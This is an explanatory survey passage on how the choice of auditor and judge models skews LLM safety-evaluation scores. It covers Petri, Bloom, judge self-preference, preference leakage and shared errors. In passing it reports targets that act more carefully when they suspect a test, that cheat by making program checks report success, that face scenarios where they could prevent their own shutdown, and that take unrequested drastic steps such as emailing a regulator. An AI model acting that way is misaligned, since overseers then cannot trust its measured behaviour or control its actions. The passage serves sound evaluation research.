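A developer who replaces the auditor will usually get a different score for the same target. The ranking of the targets stays the same if the new auditor is tougher on all of them by the same amount, but it can change if the auditor is tougher on some than on others. In that case, the difference between two chatbots' scores partly reflects how well each one suits the auditor.

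### Splitting a score into parts

To tell these cases apart, it helps to treat a score as a sum:

score = overall average + target effect + auditor effect + judge effect + auditor–target interaction + chance

The target effect is how much better or worse a target does than the others, regardless of which model tests it, and is what the developer wants to know. The auditor and judge effects measure how harsh those two models are in general. The interaction is the part of the result that depends on the particular pairing of auditor and target.

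In an invented example, companies A and B each make a chatbot and an auditor. The table gives average flattery scores from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Auditor B, if it is only harsher | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Auditor B, if it is harsher but goes easy on chatbot B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If auditor B is two points harsher on everyone, both scores rise and chatbot A still leads by two points, because the harshness cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. But auditor B may share a blind spot with its own company's chatbot. For instance, it might not treat withheld criticism as flattery and so never test chatbot B for it, which would erase chatbot A's lead. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 2 − 0 = 2 points, and subtracting scores does not remove it. A judge that favours its own family's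 chatbot distorts the comparison in the same way.

An interaction shows that something is wrong, but not which auditor is causing it. The scores 3, 5, 5 and 5 would also arise if the two chatbots were equally bad and auditor A tested chatbot A less rigorously. An auditor from a third company, or a person reading the transcripts, could help to identify the cause. The scores do not reveal a blind spot that both auditors share. If neither auditor ever brings up a business plan, no score in the table reflects the flattery of company founders, and the interaction can still be zero.

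### Changing the models in Bloom

Gupta and colleagues changed Bloom's models one stage at a time. For the test of political bias, they compared four scenario writers. GPT-5 wrote neutral questions, Grok 4's questions had a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote significantly more questions with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for the target's opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Settings also mattered. When the researchers switched off Opus 4.1's extended reasoning, its questions became almost evenly balanced between left and right. A target that leans slightly to one side could therefore look neutral with one writer and biased with another.

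The researchers then kept the scenarios fixed and changed the auditor. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three planted quirks, four models conducted the conversations, and Opus 4.1 judged them all. One quirk made the target grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the model with this quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points higher with the other auditors.

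This is an interaction between auditor and target, because a uniformly milder auditor would have lowered both versions' scores and left the gap near 6 points. A developer using GPT-5 might have missed the quirk. The experiment cannot show whether it matters that the auditor and target share a model family, because all the targets were Claude models. Opus 4.1 separated the quirky and ordinary models best, but it had also written the scenarios it ran, and the judge was another copy of Opus 4.1. The researchers had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical settings, so its weakness here may be specific to conversation.

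Even the same evaluator can rank targets differently at different settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, and used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how well the rankings agreed. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased almost every time, so most of the changes in ranking were among the other three.

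The generator's effect on results can also depend on the judge. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) adapted Bloom to draw out rare behaviours and checked whether their results depended on the models they chose. The table shows how strongly a small Qwen model encouraged self-harm, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| | Gemma 4 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 as generator | 99.5% | 96.0% |
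| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Replacing Gemma with Sonnet as the generator lowers the score by 1.8 points, and replacing it as the judge lowers the score by 3.5 points. Replacing both gives 89.6%, below the 94.2% expected if the two effects added up. Skapars and Manino reasonably call the results stable, since every combination shows a serious problem. However, scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences, and the experiment tested only one target, so it cannot show whether a different generator or judge would change how targets rank.

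### Two auditors and two targets

In their study of Petri, Slater and colleagues ran a real version of the two-by-two comparison, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each auditing two targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 itself. In the sycophancy test, a user pressed a coding assistant to approve a faulty change to a program. In the test of *reward hacking*, or cheating, the assistant could make a program's checks report success without doing the work. Each figure is the average of 20 audits, scored from 1 to 10 by a panel of three judges from other families.

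| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | 5.70 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 as auditor | 7.40 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
| Cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | 1.68 | 1.70 | −0.02 |
| Cheating, Grok 4.5 as auditor | 3.85 | 4.78 | −0.93 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok, acting as auditors, both found DeepSeek more sycophantic than Grok, but the gap was more than twice as large when Grok was the auditor. The two gaps differ by 2.70 points. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range of about 1.0 to 4.4 for this difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok drew more sycophancy out of DeepSeek and less out of itself. Favouritism or a shared blind spot would produce this pattern.

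The cheating results do not fit that explanation. As an auditor, Grok recorded more cheating than GPT-5.6 Sol did for both targets, and it recorded more when the target was Grok than when it was DeepSeek. The interaction is under one point, well within the range of chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was never a target, so only one of the four pairings had an auditor and target from the same family. The sycophancy result justifies running the full comparison, but it is not enough to conclude that auditors favour their own family.

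The study mainly tested the effect of giving auditors extra material, which changed some scores more than switching auditors did. In one condition, auditors could read transcripts of the target attempting an existing benchmark for the same behaviour. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, Grok's cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the increase on its own, so the auditors had apparently learned little from the transcripts themselves. The abstract explains how to set tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. When the researchers used another team's instructions for a cheating test, the transcripts no longer raised the scores.

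In another condition, the auditor could borrow from a real codebase, the files that make up a program. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DeepSeek's sycophancy score fell from 5.7 to 4.1, while Grok's rose from 3.4 to 5.0. Access to the codebase therefore reversed which model looked more sycophantic, although the gap between them with the codebase is small enough to be chance. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before choosing one. Their results also suggest that a published score should come with everything the auditor could read.

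### How much of the variation comes from the auditor

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each role contributes to a safety score. The targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 took turns as auditor and judge, and both were at least as large as the target. The test had eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and law. Each combination of models ran ten times and received a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

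The researchers measured each role's contribution with *partial eta squared*:

partial η² = variation due to the role ÷ (variation due to the role + unexplained variation)

Suppose the unexplained variation is 48 units, and the choice of target accounts for 52 units, the auditor for 19 and the judge for 16. The target's partial η² is 52 ÷ (52 + 48) = 0.52, the auditor's is 19 ÷ (19 + 48) = 0.28, and the judge's is 16 ÷ (16 + 48) = 0.25. These match the published values. They add up to more than 1 because each denominator leaves out the variation due to the other two roles.

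| | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 models only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 added as auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The target mattered most, as it should in a useful test. But half of these targets had lost their tendency to refuse, whereas most developers compare ordinary models. Among the ordinary targets alone, the values were 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, so the auditor mattered almost as much as the target.

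Gautam and colleagues think that much of the judge's effect cancels when a developer compares two targets, because reliable judges' ratings mostly differ on how severe a failure is, not on whether it is critical. The auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way, because a strong auditor can push every target towards the bottom of the scale. For example, a moderate auditor might give two hypothetical chatbots 70 and 50 out of 100, while a strong one gives them 12 and 10. The strong auditor finds more failures, but it shrinks the gap between the chatbots from 20 points to 2. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the scores of the normal Qwen models fell into a narrow band.

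A stronger auditor can even make it harder to tell a normal model from an abliterated one. With the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the researchers replaced an auditor of the same size with one of 122 billion parameters. The chance that a random run of the smallest normal target scored higher than a random run of its abliterated version fell from 97% to 89%. With the larger judge, the chance did not fall consistently, so this result depends partly on how strictly the judge scores. Even so, a developer may need one auditor to find failures and another to compare models.

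An interaction between auditor and target can also arise without favouritism. A harsh auditor can lower a safe model's score a lot, but can hardly lower a score that is already near zero. The statistical model that Gautam and colleagues fitted has no interaction term, so any such effect becomes part of the unexplained variation. Even with one, it could not have detected family favouritism, because every target was a Qwen model and GPT-5 was never a target.

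The same paper also compares model families, using a Qwen model as the only judge. On English scenarios about following a system prompt, Qwen targets scored 77–91% and Google's Gemma 3 models scored 3–20%. A judge that favoured its own family could contribute to this gap, but a uniform preference for Qwen cannot fully explain it, because the gap was much smaller on the Norwegian scenarios. Gautam and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the two families from these scores, since a different judge could change them.

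### What Petri 2.0's averages leave out

Petri 2.0 used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and each tested every target with the same seed instructions. Several of the targets were Claude and GPT models, so comparing the two auditors' results could reveal whether either favours its own family. However, Anthropic published only each target's average over both auditors and all three judges.

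Averaging the scores of two auditors reduces favouritism but still favours both auditors' families over other models. Suppose a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor each score their own family's models one point too low on a scale where lower is safer. After averaging, Claude and GPT models both score half a point too low, so the comparison between them is fair, but both have an undeserved advantage over models from Google and xAI, which supplied no auditor.

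Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best in the published results, and both come from families that supplied an auditor. They may well have been the safest models, and Anthropic's researchers read transcripts to confirm some of the differences, such as Grok 4's high rate of deceiving users. But the averages cannot rule out a small advantage for the auditors' families. Anthropic could check this without new tests, because it already has 181 transcripts for each pairing of auditor and target. The third version of Petri, which Anthropic released in 2026, makes such comparisons easier for other researchers because it lets them adjust the auditor and the target independently.

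### Scenarios that read like tests

An auditor's writing style can affect a score. In the flattery example, the retired teacher might write without any typos and mention her savings exactly when a tester would need her to. A target that notices this may suspect a test and give more careful advice than it would give a real novelist.

With the rewritten instructions and realism filter in Petri 2.0, targets voiced this suspicion less often. On Claude models, the median drop was 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the filter alone and 21.7% with the new instructions alone. A target can also suspect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced that.

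*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure of realism that does not depend on what the target admits. A model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited itself for cheating on programming tasks, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of inventing them.

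Sonnet 4.5 also made these comparisons, and its written reasoning shows what made the audits recognizable. It often described the invented material as too clean, but did so much less often once the auditor had real material. It also cited artificial pressure and implausible users less often. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because a real codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

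Adding real material does not make every test convincing. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real material. A more detailed seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material then raised it only to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 was also suspicious of some genuine conversations, especially harmful ones. Sycophancy tests depend almost entirely on what the user writes, but giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did not make its own messages much more realistic.

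Newer methods leave the auditor less to invent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that begin with a real, harmless, publicly available programming session, so the auditor only has to write what comes next.

### Whether realism makes targets behave worse

The evidence is mixed on whether more realistic tests reveal more bad behaviour, as they should if targets behave well because they suspect a test. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated with more realistic tests. When Slater and colleagues gave Grok 4.5 a real codebase to use in its audits, cheating fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the target was Grok and from 3.9 to 1.8 when it was DeepSeek. The judges also rated these audits as more realistic, although they agreed poorly with one another on this.

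Slater and colleagues suggest that a real codebase may restrict the auditor's choice of scenario, or that targets treat cheating as more acceptable in a toy problem. They also reran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios. Cheating fell in three of the four pairings with their own 10-point scoring, but not significantly with the original yes-or-no grader. The coarser grader may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

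Making an audit more realistic can also raise some targets' scores for concerning behaviour and lower others'. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft several versions of each message. A copy of the target criticised the drafts, and the auditor sent the version that the target found most realistic. Scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

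The audits had become longer, more gradual and less blunt for every target. GPT-5.5 had scored worst when it took drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator after a user ordered it to ignore documented wrongdoing. The more realistic audits no longer created that situation, but they gave targets more chances to go along with harm hidden inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 often did. A change in the auditor's style can therefore alter a ranking even if every target receives the same kind of test.

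This method also lets each target influence its own test. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, so GPT-5.5's audits strayed further from their instructions. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic, the audits followed their instructions much more closely. Straying from the instructions does not fully explain GPT-5.5's lower scores, because its scores also fell in the audits that kept to their purpose.

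### Whether a target recognises its own family's writing

A target model might recognise a test more easily if a model from its own family wrote it. If the target then behaved better, its score would look like favouritism by the auditor, even if the auditor was fair.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, found some support for this idea. They showed models a single answer to a question and asked which of several model families had produced it. Models identified their own family better than other families, and many identified it correctly more than 90% of the time. But this could partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. On mathematics problems, the GPT models' F1 score for recognising GPT answers was only 0.37 out of 1. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so a model that always answered "GPT" would score about 0.36 if all nine supplied equally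 many answers. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and they identified ordinary answers rather than test scenarios.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' results do not show the same pattern. Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the audits, and each target model compared the audits of itself with real transcripts. Before any improvement, the audits passed as real 10% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 2% with Opus 4.8, 1% with GPT-5.5 and 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. If models found their own family's writing easiest to spot, the two Claude models should have had the lowest rates, but GPT-5.5 did. The rates also depend on how well each model detects tests in general, so there could still be a small family effect.

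To tell whether models recognize their own family's writing or a style that any model can detect, a study needs transcripts written by several models and judged by several models. EvalDetectBench had both, and its results suggest that Claude's transcripts differ in style in a way that every model can detect, including Claude. However, those transcripts imitated ordinary use. To find out whether family matters in a safety test, researchers would need to give auditors from several families the same seed instructions, have every target judge every transcript, and check whether targets are unusually likely to label transcripts from their own family as tests.

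## Judges that favour their own outputs

The judge in a safety test, like the auditor, is often the target itself or a closely related model. Such a judge may show *self-preference*, a tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better, so a strong judge that prefers its own answers may be right.

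### Recognising their own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one of the same article by another model or a person. In one experiment it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own. The researchers asked every question twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, because the models often chose a summary for its position. Llama 2 reversed its choice after the swap in 89% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 25%.

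GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also preferred their own summaries to each other's. If two models judged quality in the same way, the rates at which they picked their own summaries over the other's should add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 picked its own over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should pick its own 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

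The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognition leads to preference. Accuracy rose above 90%, and a model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues caution that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference, and that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

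### Deserved and undeserved preference

News summaries have no right answer, so it is difficult to tell bias from good judgement. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, general knowledge and programming instead. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers calculated two rates:

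- *Legitimate self-preference* is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its answer was the right one.
- *Harmful self-preference* is the share of the judge's wrong answers that it chose over the other model's right answer.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, had a legitimate rate of 96.6% in mathematics and a harmful rate of 86%. Both rates can be high. In an invented example, a judge and a rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 95 of them. It votes for itself on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Its legitimate rate is the share of its votes for itself that were correct, 93 out of 97, or 96%. Its harmful rate is the share of its wrong answers that it voted for, 4 out of 5, or 80%.

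Stronger models usually had higher harmful rates, but they also made fewer mistakes, so a ranking by overall ability might be little affected. The harmful rate matters more in a safety test, which is meant to find the target's failures. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

### A control for difficult questions

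A high harmful rate still does not prove favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and it might then choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing right answer the same. Then

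self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer,

averaged over the questions the judge got wrong. In tasks without right answers, "wrong" means worse than the competing answer. The table shows four results, with differences in percentage points.

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answers | Votes for others' wrong answers | Difference | Items |
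|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

In mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Without that control, it would appear to favour itself. Qwen2.5-72B did favour its own wrong answers, although it made so few mistakes that the estimate comes from only 20 questions. Its rate of 54.1% is lower than the 86% in the earlier study, probably because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts.

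The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including the two described above. Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. They also report that the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure matches the average of a ratio in their results table, which divides a judge's rate of voting for other models' wrong answers by its rate of voting for its own wrong answers. The average covers the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries. It means that judges were on average about nine tenths as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer as for their own, not that 89.6% of judges or verdicts were fair.

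Individual results also fell far above and below the average. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time and for other models' 10.4% of the time, so the second rate was 47% of the first. For Llama 3.2 3B on general knowledge, the same ratio was 167%. Bias that remained after the control was most common among larger models and in the Qwen family. The control therefore removes much of the apparent self-preference in weak judges, but less in the stronger ones that developers are more likely to use.

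For news summaries, the researchers found the opposite of the original result, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own inferior ones. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and an inferior summary can be slightly or much worse than its competitor. If GPT-4's losing summaries were worse than other models' losing summaries, a fair judge would have produced the same result. This is less of a concern in mathematics, where the results were similar but less precise when the researchers used only controls that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

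They also retested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. It did for some judges, but it often increased self-preference in Qwen models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge will be impartial because it reasons at length.

### Marking against a checklist

The judges in these experiments chose between two answers, whereas a safety judge usually scores one transcript, often against a list of criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this format with 12 judges, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. They measured how often each judge passed an output on a criterion that it had failed, and calculated

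ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own outputs ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' outputs.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. One set of criteria covered simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. On these, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two clearly so. In programming, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20.

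That figure sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failed outputs and 0.5% of other models' failed outputs would also have a ratio of 20. Differences in problem difficulty explain only part of the gap. When the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

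Another possible explanation is that the model misreads a problem when it writes the code and again when it marks the code. Pombal and colleagues did not use the previous study's control, which matches wrong answers question by question, so they cannot separate repeated mistakes from favouritism, either of which would make the model's score too high.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are subjective, so they used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Relative to how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama judges showed no self-preference, and neither did the two Claude judges by the ratio measure.

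Self-preference was stronger for criteria that described faults than for those that described good qualities. It was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. These results are discouraging for safety testing, where a judge mostly looks for faults and has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should have sent someone to a hospital.

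### Favouring relatives

Barring models from judging their own answers prevents self-preference in the narrow sense, but not any bias towards other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 in *Who Judges Matters*, with no judge scoring its own output.

Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Comparing how a single judge rates its own family and the others would not separate favouritism from differences in answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge did not favour Yi at all, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers as strong and Yi's as weak. The table shows the share of support that each family's answers received when paired with answers from the other families.

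| Answers written by | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.)

All four judges favoured answers from their own model family, by 6.7 points on average, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models. A bigger problem was that the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. These judges are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

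Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. On average, the judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) in a same-family answer about twice the probability they assigned each token in an answer from an unrelated model. Controlling for this reduced the statistical link between family and preference by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly linked to predictable wording, and more strongly linked to answer length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own outputs.

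### Judges that taught the target

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train one model on text written by another. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged pairs of the trained copies against each other.

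Each student has two win rates, one from its own teacher and one from the other student's teacher. The leakage score for a student is

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates,

and the researchers averaged this over the two students. Suppose GPT-4o says that its student wins 60% of the time, while Gemini says the same student wins 40%. The average is 50%, so the leakage is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Because both judges see the same answers, a genuine difference in quality between the students would not by itself produce leakage.

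Among the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Leakage is therefore not inevitable, and it may depend on how different the two teachers' styles are.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the teachers and the judges.

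| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older version | 2.8% |

The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, which may partly explain their low score. The second row is more troubling for anyone choosing an independent judge, because the preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training text that came from the judge, with no safe threshold.

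The judges could barely recognise their students' answers. GPT-4o picked its student's answer from a pair 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits, and the judges may respond to these without being able to identify the author. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

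Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a tester who picks a judge from another company may not know that the target was trained on that judge's outputs. Asking the judge whether it recognises the target's writing would not show for certain whether this had happened.

### When the answer is unsafe

A judge model that is too lenient on unsafe answers from related models would lower their measured failure rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, calls it a conflict of interest when safety-filtered versions of a model are evaluated by that model or a closely related one. Few studies have measured how much this affects results, and two studies from 2026 that looked for favouritism within model families did not find it.

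*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental-health counsellors. GPT-4o mini played the clients and judged whether the counsellors' replies were harmful. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same replies. They reasoned that if GPT-4o mini favoured its own family, the two judges would agree more often about the OpenAI counsellor, GPT-3.5. The judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of the Gemini counsellor's, so the researchers concluded that there was no sign of favouritism.

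This is a weak test, because agreement does not show which judge was more lenient. If GPT-4o mini excused GPT-3.5's harmful replies and Gemini did not, the two judges would agree less often about GPT-3.5, not more. The researchers needed to compare how often each judge called each counsellor's replies harmful. It is more worrying that the judges agreed on only 41% to 57% of replies for the other six counsellors.

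*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked for leniency by recalculating every target's failure rate with each judge alone. It found no strong pattern of judges giving lower rates to models from their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unstable results as the only judge and agreed least with people, which suggests inaccuracy but not necessarily favouritism. The lack of a strong pattern is evidence against a large bias, but it does not rule out a bias of a few points, such as Pombal and colleagues found on HealthBench.

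Even substantial favouritism could be hard to see in a failure rate. Suppose two chatbots each flatter the user in 30 of 100 conversations, and a judge misses 20% of the failures by the unrelated chatbot and 30% of those by the one from its own family. The judge is 50% more likely to miss a failure by the related chatbot, but it would report 24 failures for the unrelated chatbot and 21 for the related one. To detect this, researchers could collect unsafe answers to the same requests from several families, have people confirm that they are unsafe, and compare how often each judge misses those from each family. This would apply the control of Roytburg and colleagues to safety, which neither *MHSafeEval* nor *CAREBench* did.

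### Models that decline to judge themselves

Anthropic has tested a more open form of self-preference, in which the model knows which option is its own. According to Gupta and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test in which Claude models had to pick the best of several items, one of them labelled as their own work. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models on similar tests, such as a choice between equally good abstracts for a research paper. Their ranking matched the one in the system card, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased.

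They also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before answering. More reasoning reduced its self-preference, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. Sonnet 4 increasingly pointed out its conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing the other options more evenly.

Refusing to judge because of a conflict of interest is good behaviour in an adviser, but in an automated test it would leave scores missing, as other refusals by judges do. It also depends on the judge knowing who wrote each text, and most safety transcripts don't have author labels. A judge that favours familiar wording without recognising the author would have no conflict of interest to point out. Removing names from transcripts would prevent the label effect that Panickssery and colleagues found in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but a judge could still favour a familiar style.

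## Errors that different models share

A judge model from another company can't favour its own answers, because it isn't grading any, but it may still make the same mistakes as the judge it replaces. Suppose both judges read a chatbot's gushing reply to a retired teacher and score it as ordinary courtesy. Because they agree, the score seems confirmed, and nobody has a reason to check the transcript.

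### How often two models miss the same thing

*False agreement* is the event that two models both accept the same false claim, such as the claim that a flattering reply is honest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often it happens from the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the *error correlation*, ρ. The correlation is 0 when the models' errors are independent, and it rises as they err on the same items more often than their error rates alone predict. The formula is

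false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The part before the plus sign is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose judge A misses 10% of a target's failures and judge B misses 5%.

| Error correlation | Failures both judges miss | Share of judge B's misses that judge A catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
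| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

The share of failures that both judges miss cannot exceed 5%, because judge B misses only 5%. If their errors overlap completely, this share is ten times what it would be if their errors were independent, even though each judge is equally accurate in both cases.

### Wrong answers in common

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated CVs. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

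The researchers then estimated which factors make two models agree more on their errors. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last row adds up the published effects for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not known |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

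On HELM, higher accuracy was linked to a much larger increase in shared errors than having the same developer was. A tester who replaces a strong judge with an equally strong one from another company may therefore remove only the smaller effect, that of the shared developer.

Rating CVs is closer to a safety judge's work because it has no definite right answer. The researchers compared 20 models' ratings with their own. Between models of average accuracy from different developers, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may overstate the shared error, since one unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

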